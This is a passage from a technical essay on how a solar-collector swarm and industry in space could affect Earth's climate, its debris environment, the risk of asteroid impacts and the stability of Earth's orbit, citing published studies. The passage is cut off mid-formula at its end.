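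The black outer layer may account for the difference. To bring the estimate down to 3 K, the inner face would have to emit only about a quarter as much heat as a black surface at the same temperature, so that four fifths of the heat left through the outer face. That is plausible for bare semiconductor, but the abstract gives no figure. Peters may instead have treated the infrared as a beam that strikes only Earth's disc. That assumption would also give less than 3 K, but for a closed sphere at 1 AU it would give only 63 K of warming, not 140 K. The discrepancy remains unresolved, but even if the higher estimate is right, a swarm of this kind could stay within 3 K if it were a third of the size.

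### Sending the heat somewhere else

For an inner swarm, the best remedy is to stop radiating towards Earth. A flat radiator emits most of its heat from its faces and almost none from its edges. If every radiator stays edge-on to Earth, the swarm can give off the Sun's entire output and still send very little heat towards Earth. The collectors have to face the Sun, so the backs of those on Earth's side of the swarm face Earth and would need insulation. A single polished metal film that emits 3% as much as a black surface would still let through about 10 W/m², enough to warm Earth by nearly 3 K. Several layers would reduce this further.

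The radiators have to stay almost exactly edge-on to Earth. A radiator tilted by an angle δ from edge-on sends Earth 2 sin δ times as much heat as it would if it radiated evenly in all directions. The average tilt has to stay under about 0.2° to keep the added energy below 1%, or about 1° to keep warming below 3 K. Seen from a collector at Mercury's distance, Earth moves by about 3° a day on average, so the radiators would have to keep turning slowly. Insulation and separate radiators add mass to each collector but take no energy from the swarm. The extra mass would be the biggest problem for light mirrors that rely on sunlight to hold their orbits.

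A radiator failure would affect Earth more slowly than a window failure. If the radiators lost their aim while the window stayed open, Earth would gain up to 340 W/m². At first, this would warm the top hundred metres of the ocean by about 2 K a month, and land would warm faster. People would have months to respond to a complete failure, but probably not enough time to relocate. If the collectors lost all control, those in Earth's plane would also close the window, leaving Earth dark and cool instead of hot.

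Closed outer shells are much harder to fix. Coating the inner face with a material that radiates poorly works for a swarm with large gaps, but not for a closed shell. A wall that emits little infrared also absorbs little, so the infrared it emits keeps reflecting around the inside. In a closed shell, it builds up until it is as intense as between black walls at the same temperature. Wright accounts for this by counting how many times, on average, such a photon crosses the sphere. Gaps let the infrared escape. If 5% of the shell is open and the inner face emits 5% as much infrared as a black surface would, the infrared reaching Earth falls by about half.

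Adding radiators to the outside of a closed shell does not help much either, because radiators packed close together mostly heat each other. However many are added, a structure at a given temperature can radiate no more than a smooth black surface wrapped around it at the same temperature. To cool the entire shell to 119 K, the temperature of a shell at 11 AU, the radiators would have to extend to about 11 AU.

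The neighbours could in principle cool the inner face without enlarging the shell by pumping heat from it to warmer radiators on the outside. At 2.13 AU, even ideal pumps would need at least 56% of the captured energy to hold the inner face at 119 K. Solar cells that convert 25% of the light could not supply that much power.

Placing the swarm farther out is simpler but takes more material. A sphere at 11 AU has about 120 times the area of one at Earth's distance. Spread over that sphere, Sandberg's inventory of rocky material without Earth would fall from about 21 kg per square metre at 1 AU to around 180 g, less than half the weight of the silicon alone in the panels Peters describes. That would still be enough for thin film, and the builders could also use material from the outer planets.

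A partial outer swarm doesn't need to be as far away as a complete one, and it doesn't need refrigeration. If its panels are black on both faces and all the energy they absorb becomes heat, a swarm at 2.13 AU can cover about 8% of the sphere before it warms Earth by 3 K. At Jupiter's distance, it can cover nearly half. Panels that send most of their heat outwards could cover more, as long as enough gaps remain.

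A sunshade could offset some of the infrared by blocking sunlight. Cancelling the 27 W/m² from my crude version of the partial swarm would require dimming sunlight by 11%, which plants could survive. But no sunshade could keep Earth habitable inside a closed shell less than about 2.4 AU from the Sun, because the infrared alone would exceed all the energy Earth absorbs today. Blocking an inner swarm's infrared but not sunlight would take a ring about 1.3 million km across at L1 (the point 1.5 million km sunward of Earth), with sunlight passing through the middle. Turning the swarm's radiators edge-on to Earth looks far easier.

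### Light returned to the Sun

A swarm also sends some energy back to the Sun. In *Evolutionary and Observational Consequences of Dyson Sphere Feedback* (2022), Macy Huston and Jason Wright modelled the effects of returning between 1% and 50% of a star's light to it, for stars of 0.2 to 2 solar masses.

When a swarm returns some of its star's light, the added energy can make the star expand and cool, because the gas moves outwards against gravity. Small stars respond most, since churning gas carries the energy deep inside. In Huston and Wright's models of stars with 0.2 and 0.4 times the Sun's mass, returning more than about 1% of the light changed the rate of fusion by at least 1%. The Sun's churning layer is much shallower, and they found no significant change in fusion for a star like the Sun. Its surface temperature shifted by 1% only once the swarm returned about 6% of the light.

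Ordinary waste heat falls far below that. A closed black sphere of radius R returns (R☉/R)² of the Sun's output to the Sun, where R☉ is the Sun's radius. This is 0.002% at Earth's distance and 0.014% at Mercury's. Returning 6% would require a sphere about four solar radii from the Sun's centre, at nearly 3,000 K, or mirrors that reflect that much light straight back.

Light that the swarm returned to the Sun would affect Earth before it affected the Sun's interior. Energy that heats only the Sun's surface soon leaves again, so the Sun would look brighter through a gap in the swarm by roughly the share returned. A black sphere at ten solar radii returns 1%, which would use up the whole 1% margin for Earth's climate even if the swarm sent none of its waste heat towards Earth.

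### Heat released on Earth

Industry on the planet itself needs no swarm to overheat it. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, asked how long an Earth-like planet stays habitable if its inhabitants' energy use keeps growing. They add a term to the energy balance:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

S is the incoming sunlight, A the fraction reflected, Q the industrial heat per square metre and T the surface temperature. The factor τ stands for the greenhouse effect. The warming ΔT, as a fraction of the original temperature T₀, is then

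ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / (1 − A)S)^(1/4) − 1.

Their Q is roughly equal to total energy use, because most energy sources lose at least half their energy as heat straight away and the rest becomes heat later. In 2022 humanity's energy use averaged about 0.04 W/m² over the globe, against 2.7 W/m² for the heating effect of added greenhouse gases, so industrial heat is a tiny part of present warming. It becomes important if energy use keeps growing exponentially, as the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko pointed out in 1969. He expected industrial heat to rival the Sun's heat in less than two hundred years, which implies growth of about 5% a year.

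Balbi and Lingam set two main thresholds. A rapid warming of 6 K might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity, according to earlier modelling of how the loss of one species affects others. Warming of 42 K would raise the average surface temperature to about 330 K, where a moist greenhouse could begin. They also discuss a limit of 12 K, at which large parts of Earth would become too hot for humans and other placental mammals. The table shows the results of their formula for growth from the 2022 level.

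| Warming | Industrial heat, W/m² | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% | Years at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 K | 20 | 630 | 310 | 210 |
| 12 K | 42 | 700 | 350 | 240 |
| 42 K | 172 | 840 | 420 | 280 |

Their main result is that growth in energy use of about 1% a year makes the planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth. That figure is rounded; starting from the energy use of 1800, the same formula gives about 970 years to the 6 K threshold and 1,180 years to the 42 K threshold.

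A further calculation in the paper, for planets that begin at the cold outer edge of the habitable zone, also gives less than 1,000 years at 1% growth, but it seems to contain a unit error. The formula gives about 1,350 years for a Sun-like star if sunlight is entered in watts per square metre. The ceiling on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by power use, is then nearly 1.2. The paper's ceiling of 0.85 to 0.9 results only if sunlight is entered as a fraction of what Earth receives. This possible error does not affect the table above.

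The model is very simple and omits climate feedbacks, which would make each threshold arrive sooner. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations for heavily industrialised regions, where it gave 0.36 K of warming and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 K. Because growth is exponential, such errors change the dates fairly little. At 1% growth, cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay each threshold by only about 230 years. The weakest assumption is the growth itself, since nobody knows whether it would continue for centuries on a visibly overheating planet.

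Solar power generated on the ground heats Earth less than fusion or fission does. Sunlight would have warmed Earth anyway, so panels add heat only by absorbing light that the ground or clouds would have reflected. For perfectly black panels, Balbi and Lingam put the added heat at 30% of the power captured. Even a planet covered in them would absorb no more than 340 W/m², which in their model warms the surface by about 27 K. This limit doesn't apply to power from fusion or fission, or to power beamed down from a swarm.

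### Neighbours who start on Earth

The machines that build a swarm would probably come from Earth, and their industry might grow much faster than 1% a year. If it began at today's total energy use and doubled annually, it would release 20 W/m² after nine years and 172 W/m² after about twelve. Because the oceans would delay the warming, the top hundred metres of water would have warmed by only about 2 K when the heat release reached the level that eventually brings 6 K. If the machines took even a few more years to wind down, stopping at the first clear sign of trouble would be too late.

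Lack of fuel would not limit industry on Earth, because the deuterium in seawater could supply several thousand times the energy needed to boil the oceans away. Boiling them would take about 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules. All the sunlight that Earth absorbs would take a thousand years to deliver that much, even if no heat escaped. An industry ten times as powerful would take about a century, and people would die of heat long before the oceans boiled away.

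Whether Earth recovered would depend on how far the heating had gone. Industrial heat stops when the machines do, unlike the greenhouse effect of carbon dioxide, which lasts for many thousands of years. The ocean would release its stored heat over decades to centuries. A short moist greenhouse would not empty the oceans, because losing that much hydrogen to space takes hundreds of millions of years. But extinct species would not come back, and a climate that had entered a runaway greenhouse might stay hot after the industry was gone.

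The neighbours could avoid this by moving their growth off the planet early. Industry on Earth could use about 1,200 terawatts, sixty times today's total, before its heat reached 1% of the energy Earth absorbs. That is ample for sending machines into space, and Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels. If industry's energy use doubled every year, stopping at 1,200 terawatts instead of at the 6 K threshold would give up about three years of growth on Earth, while growth could continue elsewhere.

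The same limit would apply to people who stayed on Earth. If they started from today's energy use and increased it by 1% a year, using sources other than the sunlight that already falls on Earth, they would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 410 years. After that, they would have to stop increasing their energy use, move their heavy industry into space or shade the planet to offset their waste heat.

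## Debris, asteroid mining and collisions

Moving heavy industry off Earth removes its waste heat from the planet, but adds machinery, waste rock and asteroids moved onto new orbits to the space around Earth. Small debris burns up in the atmosphere, so it threatens satellites far more than people on the ground. Larger bodies can pass through the atmosphere, and a big enough cloud of fine dust would reduce the sunlight reaching Earth.

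### Waste from asteroid mining

Near-Earth asteroids will probably attract the first miners because their orbits are similar to Earth's, but this also means that mining debris can cross Earth's path. Fladeland, Boley and Byers (2019), in *Meteoroid Stream Formation Due to the Extraction of Space Resources from Asteroids*, simulated this debris for four asteroids at least 400 m across that may hold a lot of water: Bennu, Ryugu, 1989 UQ and 2005 YU55. Each simulation covered a century, and in the first ten years the asteroid shed 3,000 particles in each of six sizes, with radii from 0.0022 to 0.76 mm. The particles left in random directions at a typical speed of 1 m/s, well above Ryugu's escape speed of 0.37 m/s.

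Sunlight pushes the smallest grains hard enough to spread them around the whole orbit quickly. In the simulation, the largest grains from Ryugu stayed near the asteroid for 50 years, until a close pass by Earth scattered them. By the end of the century they had also spread around the whole orbit, and Earth crossed the stream once a year. Bennu's larger debris stayed bunched together because the simulation ended shortly before Bennu's next close pass.

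To compare these streams with natural meteoroids, Fladeland and colleagues assumed that miners would lose 1% of the asteroid's mass in each of the six grain sizes. For Ryugu, that is 27 million tonnes in ten years, or about enough rock each day to cover a soccer pitch one metre deep. Under this assumption, the largest grains from Ryugu and 2005 YU55 outnumbered natural meteoroids while Earth was crossing the streams. (In their conclusion, the researchers wrote that the smallest grains did so, but their results show that it was the largest.) The grains would approach at 4 to 14 km/s, slower than the major meteor showers but fast enough to damage a satellite or a base on the Moon.

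Streams of this size would not affect Earth's climate. Blocking 1% of the planet's sunlight would take about 10¹⁹ kg of dust, assuming grains with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre spread evenly around the Sun just inside Earth's orbit. That is 400 million times the mass of the Ryugu stream, but only about half a percent of the asteroid belt's mass. Neighbours who dismantled the whole belt would therefore have to limit how much fine dust they released. Dust released in the belt would take roughly 10,000 years or more to drift in to Earth, so the risk is greatest if they bring the asteroids inwards before processing them.

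### Steering asteroids

The simulations leave out the push that the waste gives the asteroid. Throws in random directions cancel out, but miners might well throw everything off the same side. If 6% of the mass left in one direction at 1 m/s, the asteroid's speed would change by about 6 cm/s. A push along the direction of travel also changes how long each orbit takes, so the displacement keeps growing. After another ten years, the asteroid would be about 57,000 km, or nine times Earth's radius, from where it would otherwise have been, which is enough to turn a near miss into a hit.

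Someone could also steer an asteroid into Earth on purpose. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, argued that technology for deflecting asteroids might be more dangerous than the asteroids. They estimated that natural impacts large enough to disrupt civilisation happen once every few hundred thousand years, a chance of one in a few thousand per century. Steering a harmless asteroid into Earth is harder than steering a dangerous one away, but not by orders of magnitude. With two colleagues, they calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put the asteroid 1991 OA on a collision course in 2070. If astronomers catalogued the 2,000 or so kilometre-sized bodies thought to cross Earth's orbit, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and redirect it towards Earth.

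Sagan and Ostro did not expect safeguards against the misuse of asteroid deflection to be reliable enough. They considered either sharing the technology among many nations, so that each could counter misuse by another, or restricting it to the United Nations, but called both options wildly unrealistic at the time. They recommended surveying asteroids before building a deflector. If the survey found a threatening asteroid, people would probably have decades to build one, so waiting would have almost no downside.

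The political scientist Daniel Deudney extended the argument to space settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argued that expansion into the solar system would make a catastrophe on Earth more likely, partly because rival settlements could use asteroids as weapons.

An asteroid makes a poor weapon for a state on Earth. It takes years to arrive, other states may see it coming, and any country able to move one could probably build nuclear missiles that reach their targets within an hour. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, rejects the worry in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, but its argument starts with the near term, and neighbours who move asteroids routinely would belong to a much later period. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord considered a self-inflicted impact extremely unlikely, but possibly still a bigger risk than a natural one.

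Bennu gives an idea of the damage. It is 490 m across and has a mass of 7.3 × 10¹⁰ kg. At 20 km/s, the typical impact speed that Sagan and Ostro give, its kinetic energy is

½ × 7.3 × 10¹⁰ kg × (20,000 m/s)² ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁹ joules,

or about 3,500 megatons of TNT. This is 70 times the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. Bennu is a loose pile of rubble, and a solid stony asteroid 500 m across would release about 8,500 megatons. Either could destroy a country. Neither comes close to the 100,000 megatons, from a body about 1.5 km across, at which Sagan and Ostro expected agriculture to fail worldwide and more than a billion people to die. An attacker who wanted to empty the reserve would need a larger asteroid or many small ones.

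Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait doesn't help an Earth reserve whose neighbours already move asteroids. The extra danger depends on how many parties can move them. If one civilisation controls the swarm, asteroids add little to its power, because it could kill everyone on Earth more simply by blocking the planet's sunlight. If thousands of independent mining companies work near Earth, any of them could cause an impact through malice or a navigation error. A rule against moving large bodies onto orbits that pass near Earth would reduce both risks, if somebody tracks every large body and can push it back.

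The same tracking would protect Earth from natural impacts. Sagan and Ostro estimated that an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe occurs roughly every 500,000 years. Without protection, a reserve that lasted a billion years would suffer about 2,000 of them. Several would probably be like the one 66 million years ago that killed the dinosaurs and about three quarters of other species. Earth's neighbours could mine the threatening asteroids or nudge them aside decades in advance.

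Comets from the outer solar system are a harder problem for people on Earth. Sagan and Ostro estimate that comets make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard, and those on long orbits may be detected only a few months before impact. They suggest that detectors far from the Sun might one day allow earlier warning. A civilisation with industry throughout the solar system could easily place them there.

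### Collisions inside a swarm

The collectors in a swarm can also hit each other. Two circular orbits of the same size around the Sun always cross at two points, however they tilt. Collectors on such orbits avoid collisions only if they pass the crossings at different times, which requires steering. Brian Lacki's *Ground to Dust* works out what happens once the steering stops.

For a thick swarm on random orbits, a collector can expect its first collision after roughly

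t = P / 2πF,

where P is the time an orbit takes and F is the coverage, the collectors' total area as a share of a full sphere. Twice the coverage means half the time. The size of each collector drops out, because a given area contains either a few large targets or many small ones. Size does matter in a sparse swarm, where a few hundred objects may orbit for a long time before any two meet. Lacki's example is a set of screens, each as wide as Earth, that an alien civilisation might build as a signal. Their orbits tilt at many different angles, so that distant astronomers in any direction could see a screen cross the star. About 340 such screens on random orbits at Earth's distance from the Sun would last around a million years before a typical one collided with another.

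After the first few collisions, debris does most of the damage. Lacki assumes that collectors are slightly tougher than today's satellites and shatter when hit by an object of similar size at about half a kilometre per second. Collectors near Mercury's distance orbit at 48 km/s. At such speeds, the first fragments are too small to destroy a collector, but they blast out craters, and some of the pieces from these craters are large enough to destroy the next collector. This is a collisional cascade, in which each collision makes fragments that cause more collisions. In Lacki's simulations, the time the cascade takes falls steeply with speed v, roughly as v^(−8/3).

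His formulas give the following times for three swarms. The last column shows how quickly Jupiter's gravity would disturb a swarm whose orbits did not cross at the start.

| Swarm | Typical wait for a collision | Time for a cascade to destroy the swarm | Time scale of Jupiter's disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full sphere of area at Mercury's distance | 2 weeks | 6 hours | 610,000 years |
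| Full sphere of area at Earth's distance | 2 months | 2 days | 150,000 years |
| 22% of a sphere at 2.13 AU (the solar-cell swarm Peters proposed) | 2 years | 2 months | 47,000 years |

The cascade takes less time than the average wait for a collision because a few early collisions produce enough debris to destroy everything else. These are order-of-magnitude estimates from a model that treats the debris as evenly mixed and gives every fragment the same strength, while real satellites have parts that break off easily. Better materials would not prevent a cascade close to the Sun. Lacki finds that collisions at around 11 km/s would break up even collectors as strong as chemical bonds allow.

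Builders can delay all this by arranging the swarm so that no orbits cross. Lacki suggests nested circular belts, each slightly larger than the last and tilted slightly more, so that neighbouring collectors move in nearly the same direction. But each belt needs its own layer of space, so only a limited number fit.

This arrangement conflicts with the quarter-year orbits that would keep heavy collectors out of Earth's light without constant steering. Those orbits are all the same size, so they all cross. The neighbours would have to choose between a layout that keeps sunlight reaching Earth when steering fails and one that keeps the swarm intact.

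Nested belts are not permanent either, because the planets' gravity disturbs their orbits. Jupiter has the strongest effect at most distances. If a collector's orbit is tilted by more than about 39° from the plane of Jupiter's orbit, Jupiter's pull gradually makes it less tilted and more elongated, and the collector begins to cross other belts. A swarm that collects light in every direction needs many orbits tilted that steeply. Even gentle collisions between neighbours make the collectors' speeds more varied over time, until later collisions become destructive. A rotating collector also radiates more strongly from its warmer side, which slowly pushes it off course.

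Orbits in the solar system are most stable between about 0.04 and 0.2 AU from the Sun, well inside Mercury's orbit. General relativity makes orbits there rotate slowly, which suppresses the effect of Jupiter's pull. The region suits heavy collectors better than light ones because uneven heating, which disturbs light objects more, is strongest close to the Sun.

Lacki points out that a civilisation could also remove the disturbing planets. Dismantling a planet like Earth would take as much energy as the Sun emits in a few days, and ejecting Jupiter would take decades of the Sun's output. Earth is one of the disturbing planets for a swarm near its orbit, so this option could threaten a plan to keep it as a reserve. Removing the other planets would also affect Earth's orbit.

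Upkeep is much easier than demolition. A collector can steer without propellant by tilting to reflect sunlight. At Earth's distance from the Sun, a heavy structure of 1,000 kg per square metre could change its speed this way by about 0.14 km/s every thousand years, and it has tens of thousands of years to correct for the planets' effects on its orbit. The mirrors in the Mercury plan are so much lighter and closer to the Sun that they could change speed by more than that in a single year. Avoiding collisions is therefore a matter of reliability, because machines would have to keep the swarm in order for millions of years. Lacki thinks this is more plausible if the machines can copy and repair themselves.

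### What a shattered swarm would do to Earth

Lacki's formulas for what distant astronomers would see of a dead swarm also give its effect on a planet in the same system. That effect depends mostly on the thickness of the collectors. Half of Mercury would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick. Ground into grains with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre, that sheet could cover almost 400 times its original area. If 0.003% of the swarm became dust like this and drifted across Earth's window, it would block 1% of the planet's sunlight. A badly maintained swarm could therefore change Earth's climate long before it broke up.

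A film a thousandth of a millimetre thick is about as thin as the dust grains it would break into, so grinding it up would barely increase the area it covers. The collectors would first drift into the window, and then collisions would break them into ever finer dust until sunlight could push it out of the solar system. If each grain lasts about as long as the time between its collisions, the cloud would still block 10% of Earth's light after five months and 1% after about four years. Larger fragments would keep producing new dust, so recovery would probably take longer. Infrared from the hot dust would help keep Earth from freezing, but people would lose at least one season's harvest across much of the world.

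A heavy swarm would take far longer to clear. Lacki calculates that a sufficiently small grain in full sunlight leaves within about one orbit, but most grains inside an opaque cloud are in shade, and sunlight carries limited momentum. If each photon pushes only once, driving half of Mercury's mass out of the solar system takes about 80 years, compared with two months for the thin film. Heat trapped inside the cloud could speed this up. Repeated collisions might also flatten the debris into a thin disc, which would let light through in most directions. If neither happened, Earth would be dark for decades and photosynthesis would end.

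The risk to the ground depends on whether the swarm is inside or outside Earth's orbit. When two collectors on circular orbits of equal size collide and lose speed, the wreckage moves closer to the Sun and never travels much farther out than where it started. Most large pieces of an inner swarm therefore stay well inside Earth's orbit, and Earth receives mainly the fine dust that sunlight blows outwards. If the dust from a film swarm left evenly in all directions, about 150 million tonnes of it would fall on Earth. Natural infall is roughly 30,000 tonnes a year, though estimates vary widely, so this would equal around 5,000 years of it. It is also about five times the mass of the haze that the 1991 eruption of Pinatubo left in the stratosphere, which cooled the planet by around half a degree. The dust would not form craters, but it could cool Earth for a few years, in addition to the effects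 of lost sunlight.

Collisions in a swarm outside Earth's orbit can send debris towards Earth. At 2.13 AU, debris from two colliding collectors reaches Earth's orbit if their paths cross at more than about 74°, which is true of nearly two thirds of all pairs on fully random orbits. The swarm Peters described contains silicon with around 50 times the mass of the asteroid belt. Based on Sagan and Ostro's figures, a typical Earth-crossing body has about two chances in a billion of hitting Earth in a given year. If 1% of the silicon ended up on Earth-crossing orbits, nearly three billion tonnes a year would fall on Earth at first, close to 100,000 times the natural amount. Much of it would arrive as dust, but any module that survived in large pieces would strike the ground like an asteroid.

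An outer swarm therefore needs more care in one respect, even though it never blocks direct sunlight while operating. Avoiding orbits that cross at steep angles would reduce the danger and make any collisions slower. The builders could also make the panels thin enough to burn up completely in the atmosphere.

### Crowding close to Earth

The first large group of solar-powered computers in space may orbit Earth. In January 2026, the rocket company SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to launch a million satellites that would serve as data centres. *SpaceX wants 1m extra satellites* (Forrester, 2026) reports that the application described them as a first step towards a civilisation that can use the Sun's full power. About 17,000 satellites were in orbit at the time, according to a European Space Agency count cited in *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million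 Satellites in Space* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

On 25 November 2026, the FCC approved SpaceX's plan for one million orbital data centers. SpaceX must launch the first satellite by 2033, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Marcia Smith, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The FCC said that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. The satellites would be 70 to 75 m in size and orbit at altitudes between 500 and 1,002 km (Szondy, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, 2026). Other companies have also applied, including Starcloud, which wants to launch 88,000 satellites (Advanced Television, *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites*, 2026).

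A million satellites, each with an area of 500 m², would block at most four millionths of Earth's sunlight. Collisions are a greater concern. Lacki's formula implies that if the satellites were unguided and their orbits random, each would collide about once every eight months, and there would be a collision somewhere in the constellation about every minute. Real orbits would be far more orderly and operators would steer the satellites, so this figure only shows how much the collision rate depends on steering. A cascade of collisions would do little harm to people on the ground, but it could cut them off from space. Air resistance clears debris at an altitude of 500 km within years or decades, while debris at 1,000 km can stay up for many centuries.

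Retired satellites also leave metal in the upper atmosphere when they burn up. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2023 that about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft. SpaceX's application gives the example of launching a million tonnes of satellites a year. If the same mass later burned up each year, it would be around 30 times the natural infall of cosmic dust, with a much higher share of aluminium. Researchers are still working out how this would affect ozone and high-altitude temperatures. A swarm's builders could avoid this by putting their computers in orbit around the Sun instead of Earth.

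### Leaving seven-eighths untouched

A limit on the total amount of industry would reduce all these risks. Elvis and Milligan (2019) propose in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* that humanity use no more than one eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials for as long as its economy grows exponentially. The rest would remain wilderness, which people could visit and study but not mine. The limit applies to the total, so people could use up one asteroid entirely and leave another untouched. The total excludes the Sun's material, and Jupiter's too if nobody can lift it out of the planet's gravity. The limit would lapse if growth stopped for good or if people found a reliable way to stop it when they chose.

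An economy that uses one eighth of its resources will use a quarter after one doubling, half after two and all of them after three. At 3.5% a year, roughly the growth in iron use since the start of the Industrial Revolution, each doubling takes 20 years. Elvis and Milligan calculate that a space economy growing at this rate would reach one eighth after 400 years and then have 60 years to stop growing. They set the warning three doublings ahead because people tend to notice a limit only when they are close to it, as with climate change. An earlier warning would depend too much on the exact growth rate, since half a percentage point makes a large difference over several doublings.

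They argue that the rule would require little sacrifice for centuries, because one eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's estimated iron ore reserves. They also think a limit will be easier to agree on before anyone has invested in breaking it. Their idea of wilderness comes from the US Wilderness Act of 1964. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) points out that other proposals to protect the solar system rely on similar precedents, including the Antarctic Treaty, to show that such restraint is feasible.

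Three doublings give much less warning if factories can copy themselves. Near the end of the Mercury plan, the swarm almost triples every year, so it would go from using one eighth of its material to using all of it in about two years. To have Elvis and Milligan's 60 years of warning at that rate, the neighbours would have to stop before launching the first collector.

The rule also limits only the use of material, so the swarm's builders could block all of Earth's sunlight and still leave seven-eighths of the solar system as wilderness. One eighth of the solar system's rocky material, excluding Earth, would provide about 2.6 kg for every square metre of a sphere at Earth's distance from the Sun. That is more than 300 times the amount needed for an iron film a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

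## Removing planets and the stability of Earth's orbit

One eighth of the solar system's rocky material, excluding Earth, is more than twice the mass of Mercury, so the swarm's builders could dismantle that whole planet without breaking Elvis and Milligan's one-eighth rule. The Sun's gravity would keep Earth in orbit if another planet disappeared. But the other planets slowly reshape that orbit, and the Moon steadies the tilt of Earth's axis, so removing any of them could change Earth's climate cycles or its chance of a collision.

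### How the planets reshape Earth's orbit

A planet alone with the Sun would follow the same ellipse forever. Other planets disturb it only slightly, since even Jupiter has just a thousandth of the Sun's mass. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, credits Pierre-Simon Laplace with showing in the 1770s that, on average, these disturbances leave the size of each orbit almost unchanged. But they let the planets exchange angular momentum, so over tens of thousands to millions of years, each orbit becomes rounder or more elongated, tilts back and forth, and slowly turns.

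Eccentricity measures how elongated an orbit is, with 0 for a circle. Earth's varies between almost 0 and 0.06, mostly in cycles of about 100,000 and 400,000 years. The average sunlight Earth receives over a year is proportional to 1/√(1 − e²), where e is the eccentricity, so it varies by only 0.2% over this range. An eccentricity of 0.14 would be needed to raise it by 1%.

Small orbital changes can have large effects on climate because they alter where and when sunlight arrives. *Quantifying the Influence of Jupiter on the Earth's Orbital Cycles* (Horner, Vervoort and colleagues, 2019) describes two cycles that act together with changes in eccentricity. The tilt of Earth's axis varies by a few degrees over 41,000 years, and the season in which Earth comes closest to the Sun shifts over about 23,000 years. The three cycles help set the timing of the ice ages, though researchers disagree about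 how much each contributes.

The planets' motion is also chaotic. According to Laskar, an error of 15 metres in Earth's starting position grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million km after 100 million years. Every launch from Mercury would therefore change where Earth is in the distant future. This change is harmless, because a tiny push affects which of many similar futures occurs without making the dangerous ones more likely. Only changes large enough to affect those odds are a concern.

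### The risk if nobody interferes

In 2009, Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, all consistent with what astronomers know about the planets today. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became much more elongated. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) counts the collisions that followed: Mercury hit Venus nine times and the Sun six times, and Mars hit the Sun once. These 16 cases are 0.64% of the simulations, with a 98% confidence interval of 0.36% to 1.13%.

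Earth's orbit usually changed little, but in one simulation the disturbance spread from Mercury to Mars and disrupted all four inner planets after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations of this case, and another planet hit Earth in 48 of them. These results suggest a chance of about one in 10,000 that a planet will hit Earth over five billion years, although this estimate relies on a single disrupted simulation. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) found that Earth's orbit stayed stable in all 1,600 of its simulations, and suggested that numerical errors might have caused the earlier result. But if the true rate of disruption were one in 2,501, a set of 1,600 simulations would include no disruptions about half the time.

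Passing stars are a greater danger to Earth. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, estimate that about 19 stars pass within a parsec (3.3 light years) of the Sun every million years. Almost none affect the planets, and the outcome depends mostly on the strongest single encounter. Kaib and Raymond therefore ran 2,000 simulations with an encounter so strong that the solar system has only a 5% chance of one in the next five billion years. About 11% of these simulations lost at least one planet, so the overall chance of losing a planet in that time is 0.56%.

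Kaib and Raymond estimate a 0.22% chance that Earth is ejected or collides with another planet, about twenty times the estimate without passing stars. Changes in sunlight of more than 2% were slightly more common, at 0.31%. Many of those come after the Sun will probably have made Earth too hot. They estimate about a one in 1,000 chance that a passing star changes how long Earth stays habitable. Their program may underestimate instability, since their simulations without passing stars produced fewer disrupted systems than other studies. However, a second program gave similar results for strong encounters.

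### Removing Mercury

Mercury is the least stable planet because the long axis of its orbit turns at nearly the same rate as Jupiter's. Mercury's turns by 5.58 arcseconds a year (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree) and Jupiter's by 4.25. If the two rates matched, Jupiter's small pulls would add up and stretch Mercury's orbit until it could cross that of Venus. General relativity accounts for 0.43 arcseconds of Mercury's rate, which helps keep the two rates apart. Laskar reports that without relativity, the chance of a planetary collision within five billion years would rise to about 60%.

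Dismantling all of Mercury would remove this danger. In *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets*, all 42 collisions among 10,560 simulated futures involved Mercury and Venus. The closest evidence on a solar system without Mercury comes from *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior*, where the remaining planets were very stable after Mercury merged with Venus.

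Passing stars would remain a threat. In about a fifth of the disrupted systems that Kaib and Raymond simulated, the first planet lost was not Mercury. This share was 39% among systems that lost more than one planet. Removing Mercury would probably reduce the danger to Earth from passing stars, but perhaps not by much more than half.

Moving Mercury's mass has little direct effect on Earth, wherever the mass ends up. A uniform spherical swarm inside Earth's orbit pulls on Earth as if all its mass were at the Sun's centre, and one outside the orbit exerts no net pull. Even if all of Mercury's mass left the solar system, Earth's orbit would widen by only about 25 km.

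It matters more if they leave part of the planet behind. Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors need only half of Mercury's mass. Suppose the other half stays on the same orbit as a smaller planet, surrounded by a spherical swarm at Mercury's average distance. The swarm's gravity makes the long axis of the remnant's orbit turn backwards at a rate of

n × (m / M☉) × √(1 − e²) / πe,

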